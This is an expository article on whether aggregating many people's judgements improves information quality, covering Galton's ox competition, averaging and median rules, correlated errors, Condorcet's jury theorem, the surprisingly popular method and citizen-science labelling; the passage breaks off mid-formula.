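# Collective and Swarm Intelligence in Online Communities: Does Combining Many Users' Judgements Improve Information?

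## What collective intelligence, swarm intelligence and information quality mean

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to reach better answers than its members typically reach alone. In its best-known demonstration, about 800 visitors to the 1906 West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth paid sixpence each to compete for prizes by writing down what they thought an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton discarded thirteen defective or illegible entries and analysed the other 787. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, gave the median, or middle estimate, as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb. The median was too high by 9 lb, or less than 1 per cent, although half of the individual estimates lay outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 lb. Galton thought this "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than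 one might have expected.

Galton's published figures contain small errors. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) found from the worksheets that the median was 1,208 lb and the dressed weight was 1,197 lb. Galton had miscopied the weight in his draft and then changed the median instead of correcting the weight, apparently to make the subtraction work. The arithmetic mean, which he supplied only after a reader had estimated it from his table, was also 1,197 lb, so it was exactly right, while the median was 11 lb too high. One ox is too little evidence for preferring the mean, and the exact match was partly luck.

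The mean and the median are both aggregation rules, or procedures for turning many individual judgements into one. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe several others, including plurality rule, which picks the most common answer. They point out that the median changes little when a few people give absurd answers. By contrast, a single card with a guess of one million pounds would have raised the Plymouth mean by more than a thousand pounds.

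### Collective and swarm intelligence

Swarm intelligence is collective intelligence that arises from many local interactions with no central controller, as when ants find a short route to food by following scent trails. In a school of fish, each fish heads for its own rough estimate of where a target lies while trying to stay near its neighbours, and the school ends up moving in the mean direction. O'Bryan, Beier and Salas (2020), in *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence*, compare this with the averaging of human guesses. In Galton's Plymouth example, an outsider gathered the cards and did the arithmetic, whereas the fish produce the average by reacting to each other.

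In many animal groups, an individual becomes much more likely to do something as more members do it. This is positive feedback, and it differs from averaging. O'Bryan and colleagues note that it matters most when some members have better information than others, because it lets a good discovery spread. It could also spread a bad one, so the distinction matters for websites. A site that collects ratings privately and publishes their mean works like Galton with his cards. If users can see others' choices before making their own, the site also has some properties of a swarm.

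Researchers do not use these terms consistently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats "swarm intelligence" and "wisdom of the crowd" as synonyms of "collective intelligence". According to O'Bryan and colleagues, other researchers tend to use "swarm" for simple organisms, "wisdom of the crowd" for large human groups such as online communities, and "collective intelligence" for small teams. The psychologist Anita Woolley and her co-workers use "collective intelligence" to mean a general ability, comparable to individual IQ, that makes a group which does well on one task likely to do well on others. Baltzersen, in *Cultural-Historical Perspectives on Collective Intelligence*, reports a complaint that some definitions would include almost any collective action. Defining the term by the quality of a group's answers avoids this problem, because a group that cooperates but answers poorly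 would not qualify.

The philosopher Pierre Lévy gave "collective intelligence" its internet-era meaning in a 1994 book. Nielsen's *"Collective Intelligence", by Pierre Levy* quotes a translation that defines it as "a form of universally distributed intelligence, constantly enhanced, coordinated in real time", which puts people's skills to effective use. His premise is that nobody knows everything and everybody knows something, and he expects networks to let scattered people pool what they know. In *Interview with Pierre A. Lévy, French philosopher of collective intelligence* (Peters, 2015), he called it a scientific, technical and political project to make people smarter with computers, instead of making computers smarter than people. Lévy is describing an ambition, which measurements of accuracy cannot confirm or refute.

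The journalist James Surowiecki made a claim that one can test. Surowiecki (2004), in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, opens with the ox and argues that under the right circumstances groups are often smarter than the smartest people in them. Surowiecki names four conditions for a wise crowd:

- Diversity of opinion: each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts.
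- Independence: people do not take their opinions from those around them.
- Decentralisation: people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- Aggregation: some mechanism turns the private judgements into a collective one.

The Plymouth competition seems to have met these conditions reasonably well, but independence is harder to achieve than it looks. Statistical independence means that one person's error does not help predict another's. People who have never met can still make related errors if they learned the same faulty rule of thumb. Galton noticed that the estimates spread further below the median than above it, and suggested that competitors might have relied on a small variety of formulas. When contributors' errors run in the same direction, they have a shared bias, which averaging cannot remove and keeping the contributors apart does not prevent.

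### Information quality

Information quality is how accurate, complete and timely information is, judged against a stated standard. Accuracy is closeness to the truth, completeness is how much of what the reader needs is covered, and timeliness is whether the information arrives while it is still useful. The ox competition tested only accuracy, because the answer was a single number and nobody needed it by a particular time.

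Combining users' judgements can improve one quality of information, such as accuracy, while harming another, such as timeliness. Suppose a neighbourhood forum publishes a report of a flooded road only after twenty users have confirmed it. The rule filters out mistakes and hoaxes, so the published reports are more accurate than those of a typical user. It also delays every true report, and some will appear too late to warn the first drivers. Biologists call this kind of threshold a quorum. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science associates higher quorums with more accurate decisions, and notes that larger groups often take longer to decide and that groups can be slow to respond when conditions change quickly.

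The trade-off between true and false alarms does not always hold. The same entry describes fish near the surface that must distinguish an attacking bird from one passing harmlessly overhead. Larger shoals were more likely to dive from a real attack, but no more likely to dive from a harmless overflight.

Combining a crowd's estimates of several related quantities can also produce a contradiction. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians are not. The median estimates of 106 thousand euros per worker and 26 million workers multiply to 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Each median may be a sensible summary of the experts' views on that variable, but the three cannot all be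 true. Using means instead of medians also produces a contradiction.

### The average member, the best member and the expert

Praise for crowds often runs together three comparisons: with the crowd's average member, with its best member, and with an expert.

Matching the average member is by far the easiest standard for a group to meet. If the group takes the mean of its members' estimates, its error can never exceed their average error. Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 lb and three people guess 1,150, 1,195 and 1,285 lb. Their errors are 50, 5 and 85 lb, or about 47 lb on average, but the mean guess of 1,210 lb is only 10 lb out because the high and low errors partly cancel. If all three had guessed too high, no errors would have cancelled, and the error of the mean would have equalled their average error.

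The mean of a group's estimates is never further from the truth than its members are on average, but this guarantee can be of very little use. If ninety-nine people guess a weight exactly and one guesses 1,000 lb too high, the mean is 10 lb too high. That equals the average error, yet it is worse than ninety-nine of the hundred guesses. Medians and majority votes lack even this guarantee. When most of a group is wrong on a yes-or-no question, the majority vote is wrong even though a minority answered correctly.

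Ranking the crowd's answer among the individual answers is more informative. According to Galton's table of percentiles, about one competitor in ten came closer to the weight of the ox than the median did, which is probably a better result for the median than usual. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas to nearly 2,000 people recruited online. They took the median as the crowd's answer to numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest. On average across the questions, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people did better on a typical question. The researchers had tried to avoid questions on which nobody could be expert or everybody would be, since a crowd has little chance to outperform individuals on either kind. The crowd's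 average percentile might be lower without that filter.

When Simoiu and colleagues scored whole subject areas of 20 questions each, the crowd rose to about the 85th percentile. It rose because it was more consistent than individuals, who often did well on one question and worse on another, and not because it had become more accurate. A crowd can therefore have the best total score even if someone beats it on every question. Surowiecki describes the same pattern in jelly-bean counting, where a different one or two students are likely to outperform the group each time.

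On a single question, a crowd's best member is hard to beat. Wallis found in Galton's worksheets that exactly one competitor guessed the true weight of 1,197 lb, which beat the median and tied with the mean. O'Bryan and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the median came much closer than any individual guess, and their error shows how easily beating most members is mistaken for beating all of them. Crowds do sometimes beat all their members over a series of questions. In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) combined individual answers to a standard IQ questionnaire and found that small, homogeneous crowds scored significantly higher than their most intelligent member.

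The best member of a crowd can also be identified only afterwards. Nobody in Plymouth knew before the slaughter whose card to trust. An expert is chosen in advance, on the strength of training or a record, so for anyone deciding whom to ask, the more useful comparison is usually between the crowd and an expert. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri define crowd wisdom as the idea that the aggregated predictions of a large group can rival or beat the accuracy of experts. They expect crowds to be hard to beat where chance plays a large part, as in stock picking. Where some members are demonstrably more skilled than others, a well-chosen few might outperform the whole crowd.

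The ox-weighing competition cannot show whether the crowd matched the experts or largely consisted of them, because the entrants' occupations were not recorded. F. H. Perry-Coste, a correspondent from Cornwall, objected that most entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living, which made the result a *vox expertorum*, the voice of the experts. In *Ballot Box*, Galton (1907) replied that 800 entrants were too many for most of them to be experts, that some of the guesses were wild, and that people like to bet on things they know little about. He conceded that he had no facts to test this inference, and proposed that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation.

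### What can serve as a reference answer

All three comparisons score judgements against a reference answer, which can be a measured fact, a later outcome or an expert verdict. Facts are the most convenient. Simoiu and colleagues' questions included the population of a country, which anyone can look up. But even measured facts need checking, as Galton's miscopied carcass weight shows.

The correct answer to a forecast is known only later. In five of their subject areas, Simoiu and colleagues asked for the probability of a future event, from 0 to 100 per cent, and set the correct answer at 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This works for judging many forecasts together, but a single result is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because an event given a 30 per cent chance should still happen fairly often.

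Expert verdicts serve as the reference answer when there is nothing to measure or wait for, such as when judging whether an encyclopedia article treats its subject fairly. They are the weakest kind of reference answer because experts make mistakes, and no crowd can be found more accurate than the experts whose verdict defines the correct answer. For some questions, even an expert verdict is hard to get. Surowiecki counts choosing the best site for a public swimming pool among the problems that crowds can solve, because, he argues, some sites are certainly better than others. That is plausible, but the claim that a crowd chose well is untested until somebody defines a good site and checks the choice against that definition.

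Popularity and agreement cannot show whether an answer is correct. If the most popular answer counted as correct, every majority would be right by definition, and nobody could discover that a crowd had erred. Galton's own case for the median was political: a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. That is a reason to accept the median as the group's decision, but not to think it is true. In the competition worksheets, the exact guess of 1,197 lb stood 353rd from the lightest, so 434 of the 787 competitors had guessed too heavy. If all the competitors had voted on whether the ox weighed more than 1,197 lb, in line with their cards, the wrong side would have won by 434 to 353.

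Strong agreement is no more reliable than a narrow majority. Simoiu and colleagues cite a study by Simmons and co-workers in which thousands of people in a fantasy football league predicted winners against the point spread, a handicap that bookmakers apply to the stronger team. Favourites and underdogs were equally likely to win with the handicap applied, but the crowd picked the favourite in more than 90 per cent of the games.

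Online communities combine judgements in ways that range from people judging alone to people building on one another's work. Contributors can work entirely separately when their answers are combined by averaging or majority voting, or when many people label the same image for a citizen-science project or medical panel. Forecasters may also answer a poll separately, but traders in a prediction market, who buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, can see a price that other traders have moved. Users also leave traces, such as clicks and links, that guide later users. Norman Johnson, Cliff Joslyn and colleagues at Los Alamos examined this in 1998 under the name "symbiotic intelligence". Public votes and star ratings show earlier opinions to later voters. People respond to each other directly in discussions and in real-time "human swarms", where they settle on an answer together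 on screen. Wikipedia's editors rewrite one another's sentences, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, relies on users to rate notes that other users have written.

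## Averaging and majority voting when people judge alone

When people answer separately, the aggregation rule does all the work of combining them, and arithmetic settles much of what it can achieve. Squaring the errors turns the mean's guarantee of doing no worse than the average member into an equation:

*squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates*

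The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean, so it measures how much the contributors disagree. Writers on crowds often call it "diversity", which here refers only to the spread of people's answers, not their backgrounds.

The derivation uses *t* for the truth, *m* for the mean estimate and *x* for one person's estimate. That person's error, *x* − *t*, equals (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*), and its square is (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)². Averaging over everybody removes the middle term, because the differences *x* − *m* sum to zero. The average squared individual error therefore equals the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the mean. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the equation.

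Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 90, 110 and 130, and the truth is 100. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The mean estimate is 110, and the estimates' squared distances from it are 400, 0 and 400, which average 266.7. The difference between the two averages is 100, which is the squared error of the mean estimate, since 110 is 10 too high.

Researchers call this equation the diversity prediction theorem, after the work of the social scientist Scott Page. It is less of a discovery than the name suggests, because it is equivalent to the definition of sample variance, according to *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024). *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) adds that it holds whether or not the estimates are independent, so it would hold even if people had copied each other. It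 also doesn't imply that the crowd is more accurate than most of its members, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses. In the example, the guesses of 90 and 110 were each off by 10, as was the mean, so the mean was more accurate than only one of the three guesses.

Although the equation subtracts diversity, more diversity does not guarantee less error, because spreading the estimates out usually raises the average individual error as well. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) correctly criticizes Page for reading the equation as such a guarantee, as people often do. If the third person guesses 190 instead of 130, the variance rises sevenfold, but the mean moves to 130 and its squared error rises from 100 to 900. If instead the first person guesses 70 rather than 90, the variance also rises and that person's error grows from 10 to 30, but the mean falls to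 103.3 and its squared error to 11. The extra disagreement helped in the second case because the new error offset the errors of the others, whereas in the first case it added to them.

### Correlated errors and shared bias

Whether errors offset each other depends largely on how closely they are related. Suppose each judgement has an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two people have a correlation *r*. At a correlation of 0 the errors are unrelated, and at 1 they all rise and fall together. The variance of the mean of *n* judgements is then

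*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula comes from adding up every pairing of errors and dividing by *n*². Each of the *n* pairings of a person with themselves contributes *s*², and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) pairings of different people contributes *rs*². As the crowd grows, the term (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *r* stays the same. At a correlation of 0.2, the variance can never fall below a fifth of *s*², however large the crowd, and averaging just five fully independent judges would achieve that.

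The table gives the number of independent judges whose mean would have the same variance as the crowd's.

| Size of crowd | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few judgements. This would be true even without correlation, because each new judgement makes up a smaller share of the mean. Jack Soll of Duke University asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle (the answer is $69). In the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, he puts the typical error at $45 for one student, $35 for the average of two and $30 for the average of three. Going from one person to two helps as much as going from ten to fifty.

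Correlation also explains how a crowd of weaker judges can beat a panel of stronger ones. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, credit Robin Hogarth with showing in 1978 that the performance of an average depends on both the expertise of the judges and the correlations among their errors. For example, if ten specialists' errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because they all trained on the same textbook, the variance of their mean is 100 × 0.64, or 64. If ten amateurs' errors have a standard deviation of 15 but a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of their mean is lower, at 225 × 0.19, or about 43.

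The errors considered so far have had no consistent direction. The specialists might all be too high on one question and all too low on the next. If people lean the same way every time, the expected squared error of the mean also includes the square of that shared bias, which does not depend on *n*. If independent judges overestimate weights by 30 lb on average, with a standard deviation of 60 lb, one judge will typically be off by about 67 lb, the mean of a hundred by about 31 lb, and the mean of a million by 30 lb. The means of two such groups of a million would be almost identical, and that agreement could easily be mistaken for accuracy.

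An early experiment shows how well averaging can work when errors are nearly independent. In 1924 the psychologist Kate Gordon asked 200 students to put ten identical-looking bottles in order of weight. According to Jim Cliff's account in the magazine *The Skeptic*, the lightest bottle weighed 16 grams, each of the others was only 0.16 grams heavier than the one before, and 15 per cent of the students could not even order the lightest and the heaviest correctly. Gordon correlated each student's order with the true one, so a perfect order would score 1 and an order unrelated to the truth about 0. She then formed random groups, averaged the positions their members had given each bottle, and scored the averages. The students never discussed the bottles as a group.

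The last column below is calculated as if errors were fully independent. If one judgement correlates with the truth at ρ, the mean of *n* such judgements correlates at ρ√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ²).

| Group size | Gordon's correlation with the truth | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

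Gordon's groups fell only slightly short, which suggests that the students' errors had little in common. This is plausible, since people comparing weights by hand have no rule of thumb to share. The figure for groups of 50 deserves some caution because 200 students make only four separate groups of that size. The comparison is again with the average student, whose 0.41 is far below the groups' 0.94, but the best few students may also have done much better than 0.41.

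### Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

Many questions have no quantity to average. For a yes-or-no question, the usual rule is a majority vote, and the standard result about its accuracy is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in the eighteenth century. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under those assumptions, the majority's probability of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

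With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 75 per cent for eleven voters and about 98 per cent for 101. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate, however, when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time with eleven voters and about 2 per cent with 101.

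Real crowds are much less accurate than Condorcet's theorem predicts. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), 376 people online judged 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Individuals were right about 62 per cent of the time. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a majority vote among about a hundred such people would have been right on some 99 per cent of the claims. The actual majority was right on nearly 70 per cent once each claim had at least ten ratings.

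One of two likely, overlapping reasons is that people draw on the same evidence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information or process it in similar ways. Stinson and colleagues saw traces of this in their data. Their collective probabilities were far too close to 0 or 1 when they combined the ratings as if each carried independent evidence, and not extreme enough when they assumed everybody had the same evidence.

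The other reason is that accuracy varies widely between claims, even if it averages 62 per cent. Nearly everybody may be right about an easy claim, but most people are wrong about a misleading one, and more votes then make a wrong verdict more likely. Dietrich and List regard Condorcet's assumptions as very unrealistic for this reason, and prove a weaker theorem in which people merely tend to be competent. In their version, misleading situations can arise, but each is no more probable than an equally helpful one. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability usually levels off below certainty. If voters are 70 per cent accurate on four questions in five and 30 per cent accurate on the fifth, even an enormous crowd will get only 80 per cent of the questions right.

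A less favourable mixture makes large crowds worse than small ones. Suppose voters are 90 per cent accurate on six questions in ten and 40 per cent accurate on the other four. One voter gets 70 per cent of the questions right, a majority of three gets about 72 per cent, and a majority of eleven gets just under 70 per cent. A very large crowd gets only the six easier questions right, or 60 per cent. PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision making* describes a similar pattern in research by the biologist Iain Couzin and co-workers at Princeton. When information came from several sources, accuracy peaked at a small group size and then declined.

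Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, examined data from nine domains and found that the relationship between the size of a majority and its accuracy took many different forms. A lopsided vote that deserves trust in one domain may deserve much less in another, so a website that displays "90 per cent agree" needs evidence from its own subject before treating the figure as a measure of reliability.

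A yes-or-no vote also throws away information about how sure people are. Participants in Stinson and colleagues' study gave probabilities, and averaging a hundred of these for each claim gave the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 70 per cent for counting votes. Correcting each person's ratings for their own bias and overconfidence raised the accuracy to about 82 per cent. The researchers estimated those corrections from 600 other claims whose answers they knew. Few online communities could supply such data for every member, but a second method that needed no known answers performed similarly. Applying one correction to the whole group did not help. The plain vote remains a reasonable default for a site that knows nothing about its users. Berger and colleagues note that more sophisticated methods have trouble beating it consistently, because it has no weights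 that could be fitted to noise.

### Mean, median or plurality

The choice of rule depends first on what kind of answers people give. Plurality rule works for any set of options, including names on a ballot. The median needs answers that run in an order, such as exam grades or a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The mean needs numbers on a scale that is not arbitrary. Dietrich and List use earthquake severity as an example of where the mean can go wrong, because one can measure severity on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Estimates of 10 and 1,000 units average 505 on the ordinary scale. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100, and the estimates alone don't determine which figure is the crowd's opinion.

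On a proper numerical scale, the mean uses more of the information in the estimates than the median does. If the estimates follow a bell curve around the truth, the median of about 157 independent guesses is as precise as the mean of 100. The mean loses this advantage once a few people type an extra zero. Open websites attract such answers, which is a good reason to prefer the more robust median there.

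Online communities also attract people with an interest in the result. Suppose five users honestly estimate 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, so that both the mean and the median are 120. The user who believes in 140 can raise the mean to 140 by reporting 240. The same lie leaves the median at 120, and that user can only lower the median, by reporting something below 120. Dietrich and List prove that the median is immune to this kind of exaggeration, at least by one person at a time on one question. A coordinated group can still shift it by supplying enough false estimates.

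When a group answers several connected questions, its combined answers can contradict each other. In Dietrich and List's example of three experts estimating output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, the medians were inconsistent, and so are the means. Multiplying the mean estimates of 103 thousand euros per worker and 30 million workers gives 3,090 billion euros, but the mean estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion. Majority votes can also be inconsistent. Suppose the experts consider whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, whether passing that level would leave the Arctic Ocean ice-free, and whether the ocean will be ice-free. The first expert accepts all three claims, the second accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority then accepts each premise but rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

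No cleverer formula gets rid of the difficulty altogether. Dietrich and List prove that, for questions connected in this way, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any answers that are consistent for each person;
- always return a consistent collective answer;
- count everybody equally;
- treat competing sets of answers even-handedly;
- leave nobody with anything to gain by misreporting.

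One workable way to keep the estimates consistent is to collect opinions only on the basic quantities and calculate the rest. Multiplying the median estimates for output per worker (106 thousand euros) and employment (26 million) gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. However, the answer then depends on which quantities count as basic. If the panel had started from GDP and employment, it would have put output per worker at about 112 thousand euros, noticeably above the median estimate.

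### A crowd with the same wrong intuition

Betting on American football against the point spread, the bookmakers' handicap, gives an unusually clear example of shared bias. *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the spread with a basketball game in which the Toronto Raptors are favoured by 10 points over the Orlando Magic. A bet on Toronto pays only if Toronto wins by more than 10.

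In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had enthusiastic fans wager more than $20,000 on professional games over a whole season. The researchers had increased the point spreads so that favourites would usually lose against the spread. A wise crowd would have chosen mostly underdogs, but this one predicted favourites 89 per cent of the time, according to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a summary from the University of Chicago. Bettors who knew about the inflated spreads still predicted favourites 83 per cent of the time. Feedback strengthened the preference for favourites, which grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans explained their successes and failures in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition.

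The fans could make the same mistake without influencing each other. "Who will win?" is an easier question than "Who will win by more than the spread?", and the answer to the easier one comes to mind first. In Walker and colleagues' experiment, 248 people online worked from three statistics about anonymous basketball teams and could not copy each other. In 34 of 44 games, most of them picked the favourite against the spread. Favourites beat the spread in 26 of the games, so the preference hurt accuracy less in this experiment, but they were no more likely to do so in games where more people chose them. The faster people could name the likely winner of a game, the more of them backed that team against the spread.

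Simmons and colleagues found that fans' predictions were unbiased and wiser when the fans estimated the difference in points instead of choosing a side. The fans evidently knew enough to predict the margin, but asking them to pick a team had led them to ignore what they knew. This is encouraging for poll designers, because wording is easy to change, but it also means that a crowd's apparent wisdom can depend on how a question is worded.

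### Small crowds of proven judges

When some members of a group are better judges than others, one alternative to averaging is to follow the best member, but that person is hard to identify in advance. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey for the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

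Mannes and colleagues tested a compromise in which they ranked judges by past accuracy and took a simple average of the top few. They used about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies, of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators by professional economists. The figures below show how much smaller each method's error was than the average judge's. Each range covers ranking judges by their most recent result and by their longer record, and the figures for small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten.

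| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best past judge | 12–25% | 10–15% |
| Average of everybody | 37% | 21% |
| Small crowd of top judges | 34–42% | 24–26% |

Small crowds clearly beat the judge with the best past record, but their advantage over the whole crowd was much smaller. In the laboratory data, the two kinds of crowd were statistically indistinguishable on average, and only groups of seven or more, chosen on a long record, did better than averaging everybody. Among the economists, averaging the three with the best recent records was enough to beat the full panel. Mannes and colleagues later published a version of this work as *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), which recommends about five judges for general use.

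The correlation formula helps explain why dropping most of the crowd does so little harm. If a hundred people's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their mean is 20.8. For ten better judges, with a standard deviation of 8 and the same correlation, it is 17.9, so the smaller group does better. If the errors were independent, the variance would be 1.0 for the hundred and 6.4 for the ten. Selecting the better judges therefore helps when errors are correlated, because the other people were adding little, but it can make the estimate much worse when errors are independent.

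Choosing the better judges also requires a track record, which many online communities do not keep, and skill that lasts from one occasion to the next. Even with both, people choose badly. In another of Mannes and colleagues' experiments, 80 students earned money by selecting from eleven economists over 24 rounds of interest-rate forecasts. Only 16 of the students beat a policy of always averaging all eleven. The most popular small crowd was a pair, but always choosing the top two would have produced a slightly larger error than averaging everybody (0.51 against 0.48), while the top three would have done slightly better (0.47). Part of the problem is that people underrate averaging. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and 67 of them expected the average of the five forecasts to be off by 30, which assumes that none of the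 errors cancel.

Judges can be chosen for their effect on the group's answer as well as for their past accuracy. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes keeping those who improve the answer, which favours people who are right when the others are wrong. This approach is better suited to weighting forecasters, who more often have long records.

### The surprisingly popular answer

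Small crowds don't help with a one-off question put to strangers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a method for this situation in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person gives their own answer and estimates what share of other people will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted.

Their leading example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this also tend to know that many others will get it wrong. Those who vote yes expect nearly everybody to agree with them.

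Prelec and colleagues model this with two possible worlds. In the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60 per cent of people say yes. In the imaginary world where it is the capital, 90 per cent would. People know these percentages but not which world they live in. If we also assume that they start out thinking the two worlds equally likely, someone whose own information points to yes should put the chance of the "capital" world at 60 per cent and expect 78 per cent of people to say yes (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60). Someone whose information points to no should put that chance at 20 per cent and expect 66 per cent to say yes. With 60 yes voters and 40 no voters, the average prediction is about 73 per cent yes and 27 per cent no. The correct answer, "no", actually gets 40 per cent of the votes, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

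Prelec and colleagues show that giving confident people more weight cannot, in general, achieve the same result. They construct two questions on which two-thirds of ideally rational voters say yes, every yes voter is two-thirds sure, and every no voter is five-sixths sure. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other. Any method that uses only votes and confidence must give both questions the same answer, but voters' predictions about other people distinguish them.

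In tests on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, images of skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which the researchers also asked about confidence, it made 24 per cent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, by a similar margin, but that difference could have been due to chance.

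The gain varied widely by subject. The method nearly halved the majority's errors on state capitals but removed only 14 per cent of them on general knowledge, partly because most respondents there predicted a nearly even split, which left little room for the surprisingly popular answer to differ from the majority's. On art prices, the method corrected for a shared assumption. Professionals and laypeople knew that most works sell for low prices, so they guessed low when unsure. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority of the professionals did so only about 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high-price verdict from a half to about a quarter.

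The method cannot create knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong, and comparing votes with predictions will not reveal the error. The football bettors might be such a case if even the few who chose underdogs were guessing. A later study, *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, did find that the method outperformed the alternatives at forecasting football results, but describes that finding as exploratory and in need of replication. Asking people to predict others' votes also creates a new way to manipulate the result. Someone who wants an option to win can dishonestly predict that few people will choose it, which makes its actual support look surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to a scoring rule that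 rewards accurate predictions and honest answers, which suits a paid panel better than an open forum.

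## Many people labelling the same item: citizen science and medical diagnosis

Majority voting is unusually well suited to sorting photographs of galaxies or wild animals, because most pictures have an answer that a specialist can check, untrained people can do much better than guessing, and volunteers can label a picture without seeing anyone else's answer. Medical diagnosis shares these features when physicians read the same scan or case notes separately. On the website iNaturalist, however, where people identify each other's photographs of plants and animals, users see earlier identifications before adding their own.

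### One photograph in Snapshot Serengeti

Between 2010 and 2013, 225 automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park took 1.2 million bursts of one to three photographs. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes how more than 28,000 registered volunteers sorted them on a website. Volunteers chose from a list of 48 animals and groups of animals, which they could filter by features such as horn shape, or pressed a button marked "nothing here". A short tutorial explained the website, but nobody trained or tested the volunteers.

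The site withdraws a picture once its first five viewers report nothing, once ten viewers in all report nothing, or once ten name the same species. Otherwise it keeps showing the picture until 25 people have named a species. The species with the most votes becomes the crowd's answer, even if it falls well short of a majority. Because the volunteers classified pictures faster than the cameras took them, the site showed many pictures again, and a typical picture of an animal received about 27 votes.

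Swanson and colleagues list the individual votes for three pictures. All ten people who viewed the giraffe identified it correctly. The spotted hyena took 14 votes to reach ten for hyena, because two people chose warthog, one jackal and one wildcat. For the impala, no species came close to ten votes. Three of the 25 people who viewed it reported no animal, and the other 22 split among six species, with impala, Grant's gazelle and dik-dik getting five votes each. The published answer, impala, was correct, but presumably only because of how the tie was broken.

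Disagreement like this tells researchers which pictures to send to an expert. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, measured it with an evenness index:

−Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *S*

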